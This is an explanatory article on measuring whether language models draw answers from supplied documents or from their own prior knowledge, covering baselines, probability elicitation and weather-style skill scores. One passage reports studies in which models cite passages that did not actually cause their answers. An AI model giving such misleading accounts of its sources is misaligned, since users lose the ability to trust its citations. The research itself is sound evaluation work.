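# Measuring whether language models use supplied evidence or fall back on priors

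## What it means for a model to use a document

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and many people use one mainly to get answers to questions. The question often comes with a document, such as a contract, a medical article, or a web page. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for such material and adds it to the model's input to make up for what training left out or got wrong. Adding text doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it, and checking whether it does is harder than it looks.

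*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?" as a worked example. A model answers Berlin without any document, and when it is given a page that names Berlin as the capital, it answers Berlin again and cites the page. The second answer and its citation are correct, but the model may have taken the answer from the page, or produced it from memory and then cited a page that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which happened by reading it.

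Comparing a model's runs with and without a document helps show whether it used the document, especially when the model's probabilities are visible. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) asked two small models "Can cell phones cause cancer?" with and without a document that gave the correct answer, no. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, gave "no" a probability of 0.72 without the document and 0.57 with it. Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with further biomedical training, went from 0.74 to 0.96. Both models would be scored correct in both runs, even though the document lowered Llama's probability for the correct answer and raised Meditron's.

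A *supplied document* is any text placed in the model's input as evidence for a question, whether a person pasted it there or a search tool fetched it. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can recall from training without any document. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numerical weights that encode what it acquired in training (Augenstein, 2025, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*). The *context-free prior* is the model's answer, or its probabilities over possible answers, when it sees the question but no document. An evaluator can observe the prior directly but can only infer parametric knowledge from it. That inference can be wrong because one wording of a question may fail to bring out a fact that another would, and because a correct answer may be a guess.

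A model answers *closed-book* when it has no documents or search, and *open-book* when it does. The first term goes back to Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who trained models to answer from the question alone to see how much knowledge they had stored, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) treat an open-book answer as a blend of the supplied text and the model's prior knowledge. They expected models to rely more on prior knowledge for people and places that appear often in the training text.

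### Four cases

The model's prior and the document can each be right or wrong. Good use of evidence looks different in each of the four resulting cases.

| Context-free prior | Document | Good use of the evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep the answer, with more confidence | Losing a right answer after reading a page that confirms it |
| Wrong | Right | Switch to the document's answer | Holding on to the prior |
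| Right | Wrong | Keep the answer and point out the disagreement | Adopting the document's error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Abstain, or report doubt | Giving either wrong answer with confidence |

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) sorts answers into the same four groups. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) express the aim as three probabilities of a correct answer, one for each case in which at least one source is right. They leave out the case where both are wrong because they assume that a false document cannot help with a question the model could not answer without it. Under this assumption, accuracy on false documents cannot exceed closed-book accuracy.

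A right answer is good evidence of the document's help only when the model's prior was wrong and the document was right. A single accuracy figure combines that case with the others. With correct documents, Meditron3-8B answered 91.1% of the *HealthContradict* items correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that it switched from a wrong answer to the right one on 10.9% of items, so it already had the other 80.2% right without the document. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse with a correct document than without one, 70.0% against 77.9%. That net loss of 7.9 points combines right answers lost on 15.3% of items with right answers gained on about 7.4%.

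A model's score with documents also depends on how many of them are correct, which is a property of the test rather than the model. GPT-4o scored 77.5% with no document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one. GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.2%, 95.5% and 42.3%. The gap between the two models is only two points when every document is correct. If one document in ten were wrong, GPT-4o would average 94.2% and GPT-4.1-mini 90.2%, a gap of four points. If half were wrong, the averages would fall to 81.0% and 68.9%, a gap of twelve points.

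Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the simplest version of the problem. Two systems both score 0.60 with documents, but without them one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the documents raised the first system's score five times as much. Some benchmarks, such as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), separately test recall from parameters, search, and answering from a supplied text. The FACTS headline score averages the results of these tests with those of a test on images.

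The mix of "prior right" and "prior wrong" questions also shifts as models improve. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares closed-book and open-book accuracy across several sizes of a model called nanochat. The larger versions recalled more on their own, and the relative gain from a supplied passage shrank. A document has less to add when the prior is already right, so the smaller gain is not a sign that the larger versions read worse.

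### When the document should win

The table is based on the goal of giving the true answer, which is the wrong goal for some tasks. A program that reads contracts should report the notice period written in the contract, even if nearly every contract in its training data had a different one. But a fact-checker should not accept the claim of every page it opens. *Task Matters* (2025) counts the document's answer as correct for tasks that call for the document's knowledge, and the remembered answer as correct for tasks that call for the model's own knowledge. For cases where documents may be wrong, Huang and colleagues call the aim *situated faithfulness*, which means getting the answer right whichever source is right. Augenstein describes the question of when a document should override memory as still underexplored.

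The instruction alone can decide the outcome. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply that it had too little information. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% of the same questions right. The study covers only 37 distinct questions, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. *HealthContradict* also told models to answer from the given document, so GPT-4.1-mini's 42.3% with incorrect documents partly reflects obedience to that instruction. Whether that obedience is a failure depends on what the user wanted, which a test designer has to settle before scoring.

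### Correct, supported, caused

Discussions of trustworthy answers often confuse three properties. An answer is *correct* if it matches the facts. A document *supports* the answer if a careful reader would reach the same answer from it. A document *caused* the answer if, without it, the model would have given a different answer, or the same answer with a different probability.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the last two in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds sources that led the model to produce it. They had mainly training data in mind for contributive attribution. They argued that law and medicine may need both kinds. For example, a lawyer wants to know that a generated filing follows local law, and also which documents the model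 borrowed from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied contributive attribution to text in the model's input in *ContextCite*.

Each property can occur without the others. When a model answers Berlin from memory and cites a page that agrees, the answer is correct and supported, but the page did not cause it. When a model misreads a paragraph and gets a date wrong, the paragraph caused an answer that it does not support. When a model accurately repeats a false claim from a page, the page supports and causes the answer, but the answer is incorrect. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it.

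Correctness, support and cause also require different evidence. An answer key is enough to check correctness. To check support, a person or classifier compares the answer with the document. Testing cause requires running the model at least once more with a changed input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove parts of the input and measure how far the probability of the original response drops. If the answer came from training, removing any part should have little effect on that probability. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave a model a short summary of map data and asked it about neighbourhoods. Scoring the answers only for correctness could not distinguish a model that used the summary from one that ignored it and happened to be right, so Perez labelled every claim for both its source and its correctness.

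A model's own citations are poor evidence of whether a document caused its answer. Wallat and colleagues took a phrase from an answer, appended it to a passage the answer had not cited, and ran the model again. Command R+, a 2024 model built for RAG, then cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a stricter control and found lower rates, 9% to 15% of cited claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3% on a set of web questions. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct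 final answers, moved their citations about as often. These results show that a citation can follow matching words rather than the source of the claim. They don't prove that the answers came from memory, since the genuine passage was in the input throughout.

Defining use as a causal effect on the answer also has a weakness, because text can change an answer without informing it. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of random pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, rising on some and falling on others. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, it fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark, after a correction for sampling noise. The pseudo-words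 contain no evidence, so some of the change that follows any document may be unrelated to its content. Xia accordingly calls the comparison of scores with and without evidence a measure of behaviour, which leaves open what computation produced a given answer.

### Tests that models passed without reading

Researchers worried that models could answer without using the document before today's chatbots existed. In the 2010s they trained programs on reading comprehension, where each item has a passage, a question and an answer, and many papers reported only the score with both passage and question supplied. For *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) retrained existing systems after replacing the passages with random material or shuffling the questions, so that only the question or only the passage was informative. On one of the 20 tasks in a set called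 bAbI, the question alone gave 91% accuracy, against 93% for the full input. On the part of the Children's Book Test where the missing word is a verb, the question-only system did better than the full one, 55.7% against 52.5%. Other tests did require the passage. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the question-only system had an F1 score, which measures word overlap, of 4.0, against 79.1 for the full system.

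Kaushik and Lipton asked that every new dataset come with such baselines, and they pointed to similar findings in visual question answering and in tests of logical inference between sentences. Their baseline detected clues in the way people had built the questions. A modern model may also answer without the passage because it has memorised the fact. SQuAD did well in 2018 partly because the system had to pick its answer out of the passage. Models that write freely don't have that constraint, and in *NanoKnow*, closed-book accuracy on SQuAD rises with model size. A dataset that did well in 2018 may therefore not show whether a 2026 model uses the passage.

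Some current benchmarks use large models for this check. *RECON* (2026), which tests reasoning over long case files, first gave all 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the files, then removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of the three answered correctly. This filter is useful but coarse, because it keeps questions that only one of the three could answer and questions that only a newer model has memorised. To measure what a particular model gains from the files, an evaluator still has to test that model without them.

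### The order of work

The evaluator first records the model's context-free prior by asking every question without a document. The evaluator then asks the same questions with documents and measures the gain over the prior, using the skill score from weather forecasting. The next step is to check that the gain is real and not the kind of change that gibberish also produces. Only then does the evaluator introduce harder documents, including ones that contradict the prior, ones that lack the answer, and ones that are false. These tests also require the recorded prior. If a model answers correctly when given a false document, for example, the evaluator needs the prior to tell whether the model kept its original answer or changed its answer.

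## Record what the model answers without the document

To record the context-free prior, the evaluator asks the same questions as in the later test, with the same answer options and required format but without the documents, so that any difference between the two runs comes from the documents. Each question goes into a fresh conversation, because a model that has already seen the document can't show what it would have answered without it. For example, Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used separate calls to ask models for a probability before and after giving them a new piece of information.

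Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the probability of an answer as much as adding a document can. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability that five small open models assigned to their own earlier answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. If an evaluator used the bare question to measure the prior and the longer prompt to test with documents, a large gain could appear even if the documents were useless.

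Instructions such as "use the context" have to change when the document is removed. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps that change small. Both of its prompts ask for brief reasoning and then one of the listed options, but one tells the model to rely on the context and the other tells it to answer without any. Supplying an unrelated document instead can lower accuracy. In *NanoKnow*, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 22.6% of a set of Google search questions correctly with no document and 19.4% with an irrelevant one.

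One answer per question is rarely enough, because most models choose their words partly at random. The evaluator therefore asks each question several times in several phrasings, and uses the same phrasings in the run with documents. In a trial on cancer-treatment questions, Xiao and colleagues found that their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stabilized at 100 answers spread over 20 paraphrases. Smaller samples take less computing but give noisier estimates. If a model gives the right answer half the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is 16 percentage points with 10 samples and 5 points with 100.

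### When the model declines to answer

A prompt that tells a model to answer only from supplied documents can hide what the model knows when the documents are removed. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, tested GPT-5 mini in a system that searches for documents and answers from them. The system's usual prompt told the model to use only the supplied context and to reply "Not enough context" if the information was missing. When the context was empty, the model scored zero on all four benchmarks. The researchers then used a "best-guess" prompt that asked the model to answer from its own knowledge.

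| Benchmark | Usual prompt, empty context | Best-guess prompt | Full system with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions that combine facts) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| LOONG L1 (single facts from company filings) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| LOONG L2 (comparisons between filings) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| BrowseComp+ (obscure web puzzles) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the documents seem to contribute 86 points when the prior is measured with the empty prompt, but only 19 when it is measured with the best-guess prompt. Chen and colleagues call the best-guess score a ceiling on what the model could answer from memory, but it may be too low, because that prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. A better design is to ask the model for its most likely answer both with and without documents, and to require it to give one each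 time.

Some models will refuse some questions, and how an evaluator counts refusals changes the measured prior. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 45 times out of 100, answers wrongly 15 times and declines 40 times. Its probability of being correct is 0.45 if refusals count as errors and 0.75 if the evaluator drops them. The first method assumes that the model didn't know the answer whenever it declined. The second assumes that it would have done equally well on those attempts, which is doubtful if it declines when it is least sure. It is therefore better to report the refusal rate alongside the prior.

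### Three ways to get a probability

The evaluator needs probabilities to tell how close the model came to giving a different answer, because a single answer does not show this. There are three common ways to get these probabilities.

**Token probabilities.** Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the options have letters, the evaluator reads the probability of each letter and divides it by the total for all the letters. For options that are phrases, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds the logarithms of the token probabilities in option *i* to get a score *sᵢ*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

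P(option *i*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*)

Longer phrases tend to get lower scores because each extra token multiplies the phrase's probability by another number below one. Dividing each phrase's log-probability by its length in tokens reduces this penalty, but the results no longer give the phrases' relative probabilities under the model.

This method needs only one call, but it suits many current models poorly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that the probability of the first token does not measure the answer a model reaches after writing out its reasoning. Many commercial services also don't return token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon Bedrock among them.

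**Frequencies over repeated samples.** The evaluator asks the question many times and counts how often each answer appears. This works with any model, including one that reasons before answering, but each sample takes more compute. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 samples from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer in those sets was wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the options showed that part of the agreement came from their position rather than the model's knowledge, so the evaluator should vary their order. A wrong majority answer is still worth recording, because the evaluator needs to know about a confidently wrong prior before adding a document.

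The evaluator can ask the model to state a probability. This takes little compute and works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. On a set of film reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, stated only eight different confidence levels, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Jhang notes that if a model states 100% before reading, a supporting document can't raise the figure. In October 2026, Jhang tested asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. This reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points across all 15 model configurations tested, but in most of them it also reduced the measured response to new information, by up to 13.7 points.

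Merdjanovska and colleagues compared all three methods with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. Cost is relative to asking only for the answer. The last column gives the probability that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Cost | Share of confidences at the five commonest values | Separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
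| Token probability | 1.0× | 0% | 0.623 |
| Four samples | 4.0× | 100% | 0.573 |
| Stated probability | 1.7× | 92% | 0.661 |

None of the methods separates right answers from wrong ones well, and which one does best depends on the set-up. Kim and Kang compared token and stated probabilities on 20 model and dataset combinations. In eight, changing the prompt used to read the token probabilities reversed which method looked better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were closer to the actual rate of correct answers. The evaluator should therefore use the same method for both runs. Token probabilities suit models that expose them and answer without reasoning first. For other models, repeated samples are safer if the budget allows, and stated probabilities are a fallback.

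### Free-text answers

When there are no fixed options, the evaluator can still estimate the probability of a correct answer by sampling repeatedly, grading each answer against the answer key and taking the share that are right. Suppose 30 of 50 answers give the year as 1912, 15 give 1911 and five give other years. If 1911 is correct, the prior probability of the correct answer is 0.30, even though the model's most common answer, 1912, has a frequency of 0.60.

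If the grader changes between the runs with and without the document, the difference between graders becomes part of the apparent gain from the document. In *NanoKnow*, one model's closed-book accuracy on SQuAD was 11.4% when the answer had to match the answer key's wording and 17.3% when another language model judged it.

Another method, which takes less compute, is to ask for several candidate answers and a probability for each. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) does this by prompting for two best guesses. The usual request for one answer and a confidence gives less information. If a model assigns 90% to a wrong answer, the correct answer could have any probability from zero to 10%.

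### How strong the memory is

Two models can give the same remembered answer and differ in how firmly they hold it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured this by asking each question in seven paraphrases without a document. Another model grouped the answers that agreed. If group *i* holds *Nᵢ* of the *n* answers, the memory strength is

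S = Σᵢ (*Nᵢ*/*n*) log(*Nᵢ*/*n*)

This is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of spread. It is zero when all seven answers agree, −0.41 when they split six to one, and about −1.95 when all seven differ. The researchers' "high" group starts at −0.25, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers agreed.

Each model then received one sentence that supported a different answer, and chose between its remembered answer, the new one and "uncertain". All six models kept the remembered answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4, a 2023 model, kept it on 50% of questions from Natural Questions, which mostly concern well-known subjects, and on 13% of questions from popQA, which includes more obscure ones.

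Memory strength explained differences between questions better than differences between models. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six, yet on Natural Questions it kept its remembered answer 26% of the time, second only to GPT-4. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but kept its answer only 2% of the time, and chose "uncertain" on 42% of questions. Evaluators comparing models on the same questions should therefore report each model's memory strength alongside its behaviour, as Li and colleagues recommend.

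Entropy also hides the shape of the prior. Xiao and colleagues give the example of three options with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and another three with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Both have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, but one model is torn between two answers while the other has a clear favourite. Their method, KScope, sorts the prior into five statuses instead:

- **Consistent correct:** one answer leads, and it is right.
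- **Conflicting correct:** several answers share the lead, and one of them is right.
- **Absent:** no answer stands out.
- **Conflicting wrong:** several answers share the lead, and all are wrong.
- **Consistent wrong:** one answer leads, and it is wrong.

KScope assigns a status by running a series of statistical tests on the 100 sampled answers. It first tests whether more than half of them are invalid, which includes refusals, and then whether the valid ones look like uniform guessing. If either is true, the status is "absent". Otherwise, it narrows the options to the top two and tests whether one is clearly ahead. The labels depend on the sample size, since a small lead that is significant with 100 answers may not be with 20. Counting refusals as invalid is also a weakness. Under the empty-context prompt that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-5 mini would probably count as having no knowledge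 of Wikipedia questions, even though it could answer two-thirds of them when asked to guess.

Xiao and colleagues applied KScope to nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models from 2024, using two medical and two general sets of questions with three options each. Without documents, the models' answers were more often consistent than conflicting, whether right or wrong. Documents that contained the correct answer raised the share of "consistent correct" for every model and dataset. Some documents also raised the share of "absent", meaning that the model was guessing, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one medical set and for the Gemma models on Natural Questions.

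In a further test that included GPT-4o, carefully shortened documents made successful corrections more common for every status except "consistent wrong", where the model consistently answers wrongly without the document. For that status, naming the document's source and telling the model to trust it helped more. Averaging the gain over all questions would hide this difference.

### Models with a known or suppressed prior

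All these methods infer what a model knows from its answers. An evaluator can limit what the model already knows about a question by asking about invented words or events that happened after its training. Two studies went further and controlled or searched the training data.

*NanoKnow* uses the nanochat models because their entire pretraining text is public. It searches about 97 million documents for the answers to questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD. For each question, it retrieves the 100 best-matching documents, looks for the answer's exact words, and uses a language model to check that the surrounding text answers the question. It finds support for 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items.

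The search worked well as a test of what the model could not know, but was a much weaker test of what it did know. A 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat answered only 0.8% and 1.5% of the unsupported questions in the two sets, but also only 19.6% and 11.4% of the supported ones. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in one to five.

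Training also made a difference when the model was given the right passage. With SQuAD's original passages, the 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 73.6% of supported questions and 68.8% of unsupported ones. The paper concludes that stored knowledge complements the passage. However, the two groups contain different questions, so the supported ones may be easier.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to stop models from learning facts during training. They replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON74, but kept numbers and dates. They trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the text was anonymised. For the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters, anonymising the text reduced accuracy on SQuAD without the passage from 39.7% to 1.9%. With the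 passage supplied, the model trained on anonymised text did slightly better than the other, at 53.9% against 50.5%.

Part of that collapse comes from the test itself, because the researchers also anonymised the questions, and a question about where PERSON74 was born can't be answered without a document. But they report the same average closed-book accuracy, 2.9%, with placeholders and in a comparison that left real names in the test, which suggests that most of the facts are missing from the model. Some leakage remains because the software that finds names missed an estimated 10% to 13% of them.

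The method can't erase what an existing model has already memorised. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text, its average closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

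## Calculate the gain over the model's own prior

Weather forecasts can be accurate simply because the weather is easy to predict. It rains in Los Angeles on about one summer day in a hundred, so forecasting "no rain" for every day of July and August would be right about 99% of the time, as Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* points out. Meteorologists therefore separate *accuracy*, which is how well forecasts match what happened, from *skill*, which is how much they improve on a simple *reference forecast*. The reference is often climatology, the long-term average for that place and season. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives a 30-year average as a common standard.

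The same problem arises when a language model is tested with documents, because it may score well by already knowing the answers. The model's answers without documents, which reflect its prior, can replace climatology as the reference forecast. Its answers with documents are then the forecast under test, and the score measures only the improvement over the reference. This score is borrowed from weather forecasting. No standard benchmark for language models appears to report exactly this score, though several published measures come close.

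### The formula

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a working group of meteorologists, gives the general form of the *skill score*:

skill = (S − S_ref) / (S_perfect − S_ref)

S is the average score of the forecasts, S_ref is the average score of the reference on the same cases, and S_perfect is the score of a forecaster who is always right. The result is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones. The denominator is the headroom, the largest possible improvement over the reference.

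The guide includes an invented year of daily rain forecasts, of which 304 out of 365 were right. Rain fell on 105 days, so a forecaster who always said "no rain" would have been right on 260. The skill relative to that reference is (304 − 260) / (365 − 260), or 0.42. The guide gives the same forecasts a skill of 0.61 relative to random guesses that predict rain as often as the forecasts do. A skill score therefore means little unless its reference is named. Even "climatology" can mean several things, and *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error* (Murphy, 1988) defines separate skill scores for alternative climatological standards.

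When the score is accuracy, a perfect score is 1. If A₀ is the accuracy without documents and A₁ the accuracy with them, the formula becomes

skill = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Physics teachers know this ratio as the *normalised gain*. Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare courses whose students had started with different test scores. Here, it is the number of wrong answers the documents correct, minus the number of right answers lost, divided by the number of answers that were originally wrong. In Xia's example of two systems that both reach 0.60 with documents, the one that started at 0.10 has a gain of 0.56 and the one that started at 0.50 has a gain of 0.20.

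On *HealthContradict*, GPT-4o had a normalised gain of 0.89 with correct documents and −0.58 with incorrect ones. GPT-4.1-mini had gains of 0.77 and −1.91. The sizes of gains and losses can't be compared directly, because the maximum is 1 but the minimum is −A₀/(1 − A₀), where A₀ is the model's accuracy without documents. For GPT-4.1-mini, that minimum is about −4.

Accuracy ignores how sure the model was. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes this into account. For yes/no questions it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance has an error of (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better and a perfect score is 0, so the skill formula shortens to

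skill = 1 − BS / BS_ref

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if they would expect a worse score for doing so.

For questions with three or more options, the evaluator must add up the squared errors on all the options. If only the error on the correct option counts, a model can improve its expected score by exaggerating, for example by reporting probabilities of 61.3%, 35.5% and 3.2% when its actual probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The full sum runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes/no question it is exactly twice the score from the correct option alone. The factor of two cancels in the skill score but not in raw Brier scores, so evaluators should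 say which version they used.

### Six questions worked through

Suppose a model answers six yes/no questions, first without documents and then with them. The second and third columns give the probability it puts on the correct answer.

| Question | Without | With | Squared error without | Squared error with | Skill on this question | Log gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
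| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.2500 | 0.0400 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.6400 | 0.0900 | 0.86 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.8100 | 0.8100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.4900 | −195 | −1.66 |

On the first five questions, the Brier score falls from 0.374 to 0.1905. The skill is 1 − 0.1905/0.374, or 0.49, so the documents removed about half of the model's error. Averaging the five separate skills gives 0.68. The two figures differ because questions 1 and 4 contribute almost equally to the average, although the error fell 73 times as much on question 4.

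The sixth question shows how much one question can distort that average. The model was nearly certain of the right answer before it saw the document and gave that answer a much lower probability afterward. Over all six questions, the Brier score falls from 0.312 to 0.240, which is a pooled skill of 0.23, but the mean of the separate skills is about −32. The sixth question dominates that mean because its reference error, 0.0025, is close to zero and the formula divides by it. The evaluator should therefore add up the errors over all questions before dividing.

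Pooling gives more weight to questions with larger reference errors. Questions 4 and 5 account for 78% of the reference error in the first five, so the pooled score mostly reflects questions on which the model favored a wrong answer before seeing the documents. Evaluators usually want to know about these questions, but the pooled score shows little about whether documents spoil answers that were already right. Sorting the questions by whether the prior was right, as in the four cases at the start, shows that effect.

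A different problem arises when pooled questions share a single average reference. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two small islands where nobody can predict the weather. Forecasters can do no better than state each island's long-run probabilities, so their skill should be zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island and asked whether the temperature would exceed a threshold, with one island warmer on average than the other. When they pooled the data and used the combined average of 50% as the reference, the forecasts showed positive skill, which increased as the islands' climates became more different. If the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, the formula gives a skill of roughly 0.46.

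Using the model's own prior on each question avoids this problem, because a model that ignores its documents then scores exactly zero. If an evaluator instead uses a single figure for a test that mixes question types, a model can get a positive skill score just by knowing that, for example, questions about drug approvals usually resolve differently from questions about elections.

Hamill and Juras suggest computing the skill separately for each group with its own base rate, then averaging the results, weighted by group size. This qualifies the advice to pool before dividing. A reasonable compromise is to pool within each subject or dataset, report those figures, and average them only if each group has enough questions to give a stable figure. The six-question example shows the problem in the extreme case, where a group is a single question.

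### The log gain

Another way to score the change is by ratio. The *log gain* on a question is

log gain = log₂(probability of the correct answer with the document / probability without it)

A gain of one bit means that the document doubled the probability of the correct answer, and a loss of one bit means that it halved it. In the mobile-phone question from *HealthContradict*, the same document produced a gain of 0.38 bits for Meditron3-8B and a loss of 0.34 bits for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the worked example, the average gain over the first five questions is 0.63 bits, which means that the documents multiplied the correct answer's probability by about 1.55 (as a geometric mean). Over all six questions, the average is 0.25 bits. The sixth question lowers the average but doesn't make it unusable, because the calculation doesn't divide by a reference error.

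The closest published relative is *pointwise V-information*, which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) introduced in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They wanted to know how much a given kind of model can get out of a text, as opposed to how much the text contains. Encrypting a film review leaves all its information in place, but a model that could have read off the reviewer's opinion no longer can. For an input *x* and correct answer *y*, their measure is

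PVI(*x* → *y*) = −log₂ *g*[∅](*y*) + log₂ *g′*[*x*](*y*)

Here *g*[∅](*y*) is the probability that a model given an empty input assigns to the correct answer, and *g′*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that a model given the text assigns to it. The arithmetic is the same as for the log gain, but the log gain uses a single unchanged model with two prompts, whereas *g* and *g′* are separately trained versions of the model, with *g* fine-tuned on empty inputs and *g′* on real ones.

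V-information, the true average of the pointwise values, is never negative, even though individual values can be. Its definition requires a family of models that includes ones able to ignore the input, so the best model with the text is never worse than the best model without it. A single prompted model has no such guarantee, so its average log gain can fall below zero if documents confuse it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that some of the examples with the lowest individual values in a grammar test had wrong labels. In tests with documents, a large loss on one question is also a reason to check the item by hand, since the document or the answer key may be wrong. The researchers also trained four older models for ten rounds on a set of sentence pairs. By the tenth round, V-information was at its lowest for every model, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models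 had become less certain of correct answers well before they started getting them wrong, a change that a log-based score can detect even when accuracy barely moves.

The Brier and log forms penalize the same mistake by different amounts. If a document lowers the correct answer's probability from 50% to 25%, the squared error rises by 0.31 and the log gain is −1 bit. If it lowers the probability from 2% to 1%, the squared error rises by only 0.02, but the log gain is again −1 bit. The Brier score changes little when the correct answer's probability is already low. The log gain falls by one bit each time the probability halves, so it has no lower limit.

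This matters most when the evaluator estimates probabilities by sampling. If the correct answer never appears in 50 samples without the document and appears in all 50 with it, the raw log gain is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the counts of right and wrong answers in each condition reduces the gain to 6.7 bits. With 10 samples, the same correction gives 4.4 bits. The largest possible gain therefore depends on the number of samples, not on the document. The Brier form is safer for sampled answers, and an evaluator who prefers bits should fix the number of samples and state the correction.

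The log gain requires only the probability of the correct answer, so it suits open questions for which nobody can list all the wrong answers. It still depends on headroom. The gain from a document is at most 0.15 bits when the prior is 0.9, but can reach 3.3 bits when the prior is 0.1.

### An application to football

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal et al., 2026) provides the two numbers that the Brier form needs. It had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 men's World Cup before kick-off. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes, once closed-book and once with web search. Because the matches hadn't been played yet, the models could neither remember the results nor look them up.

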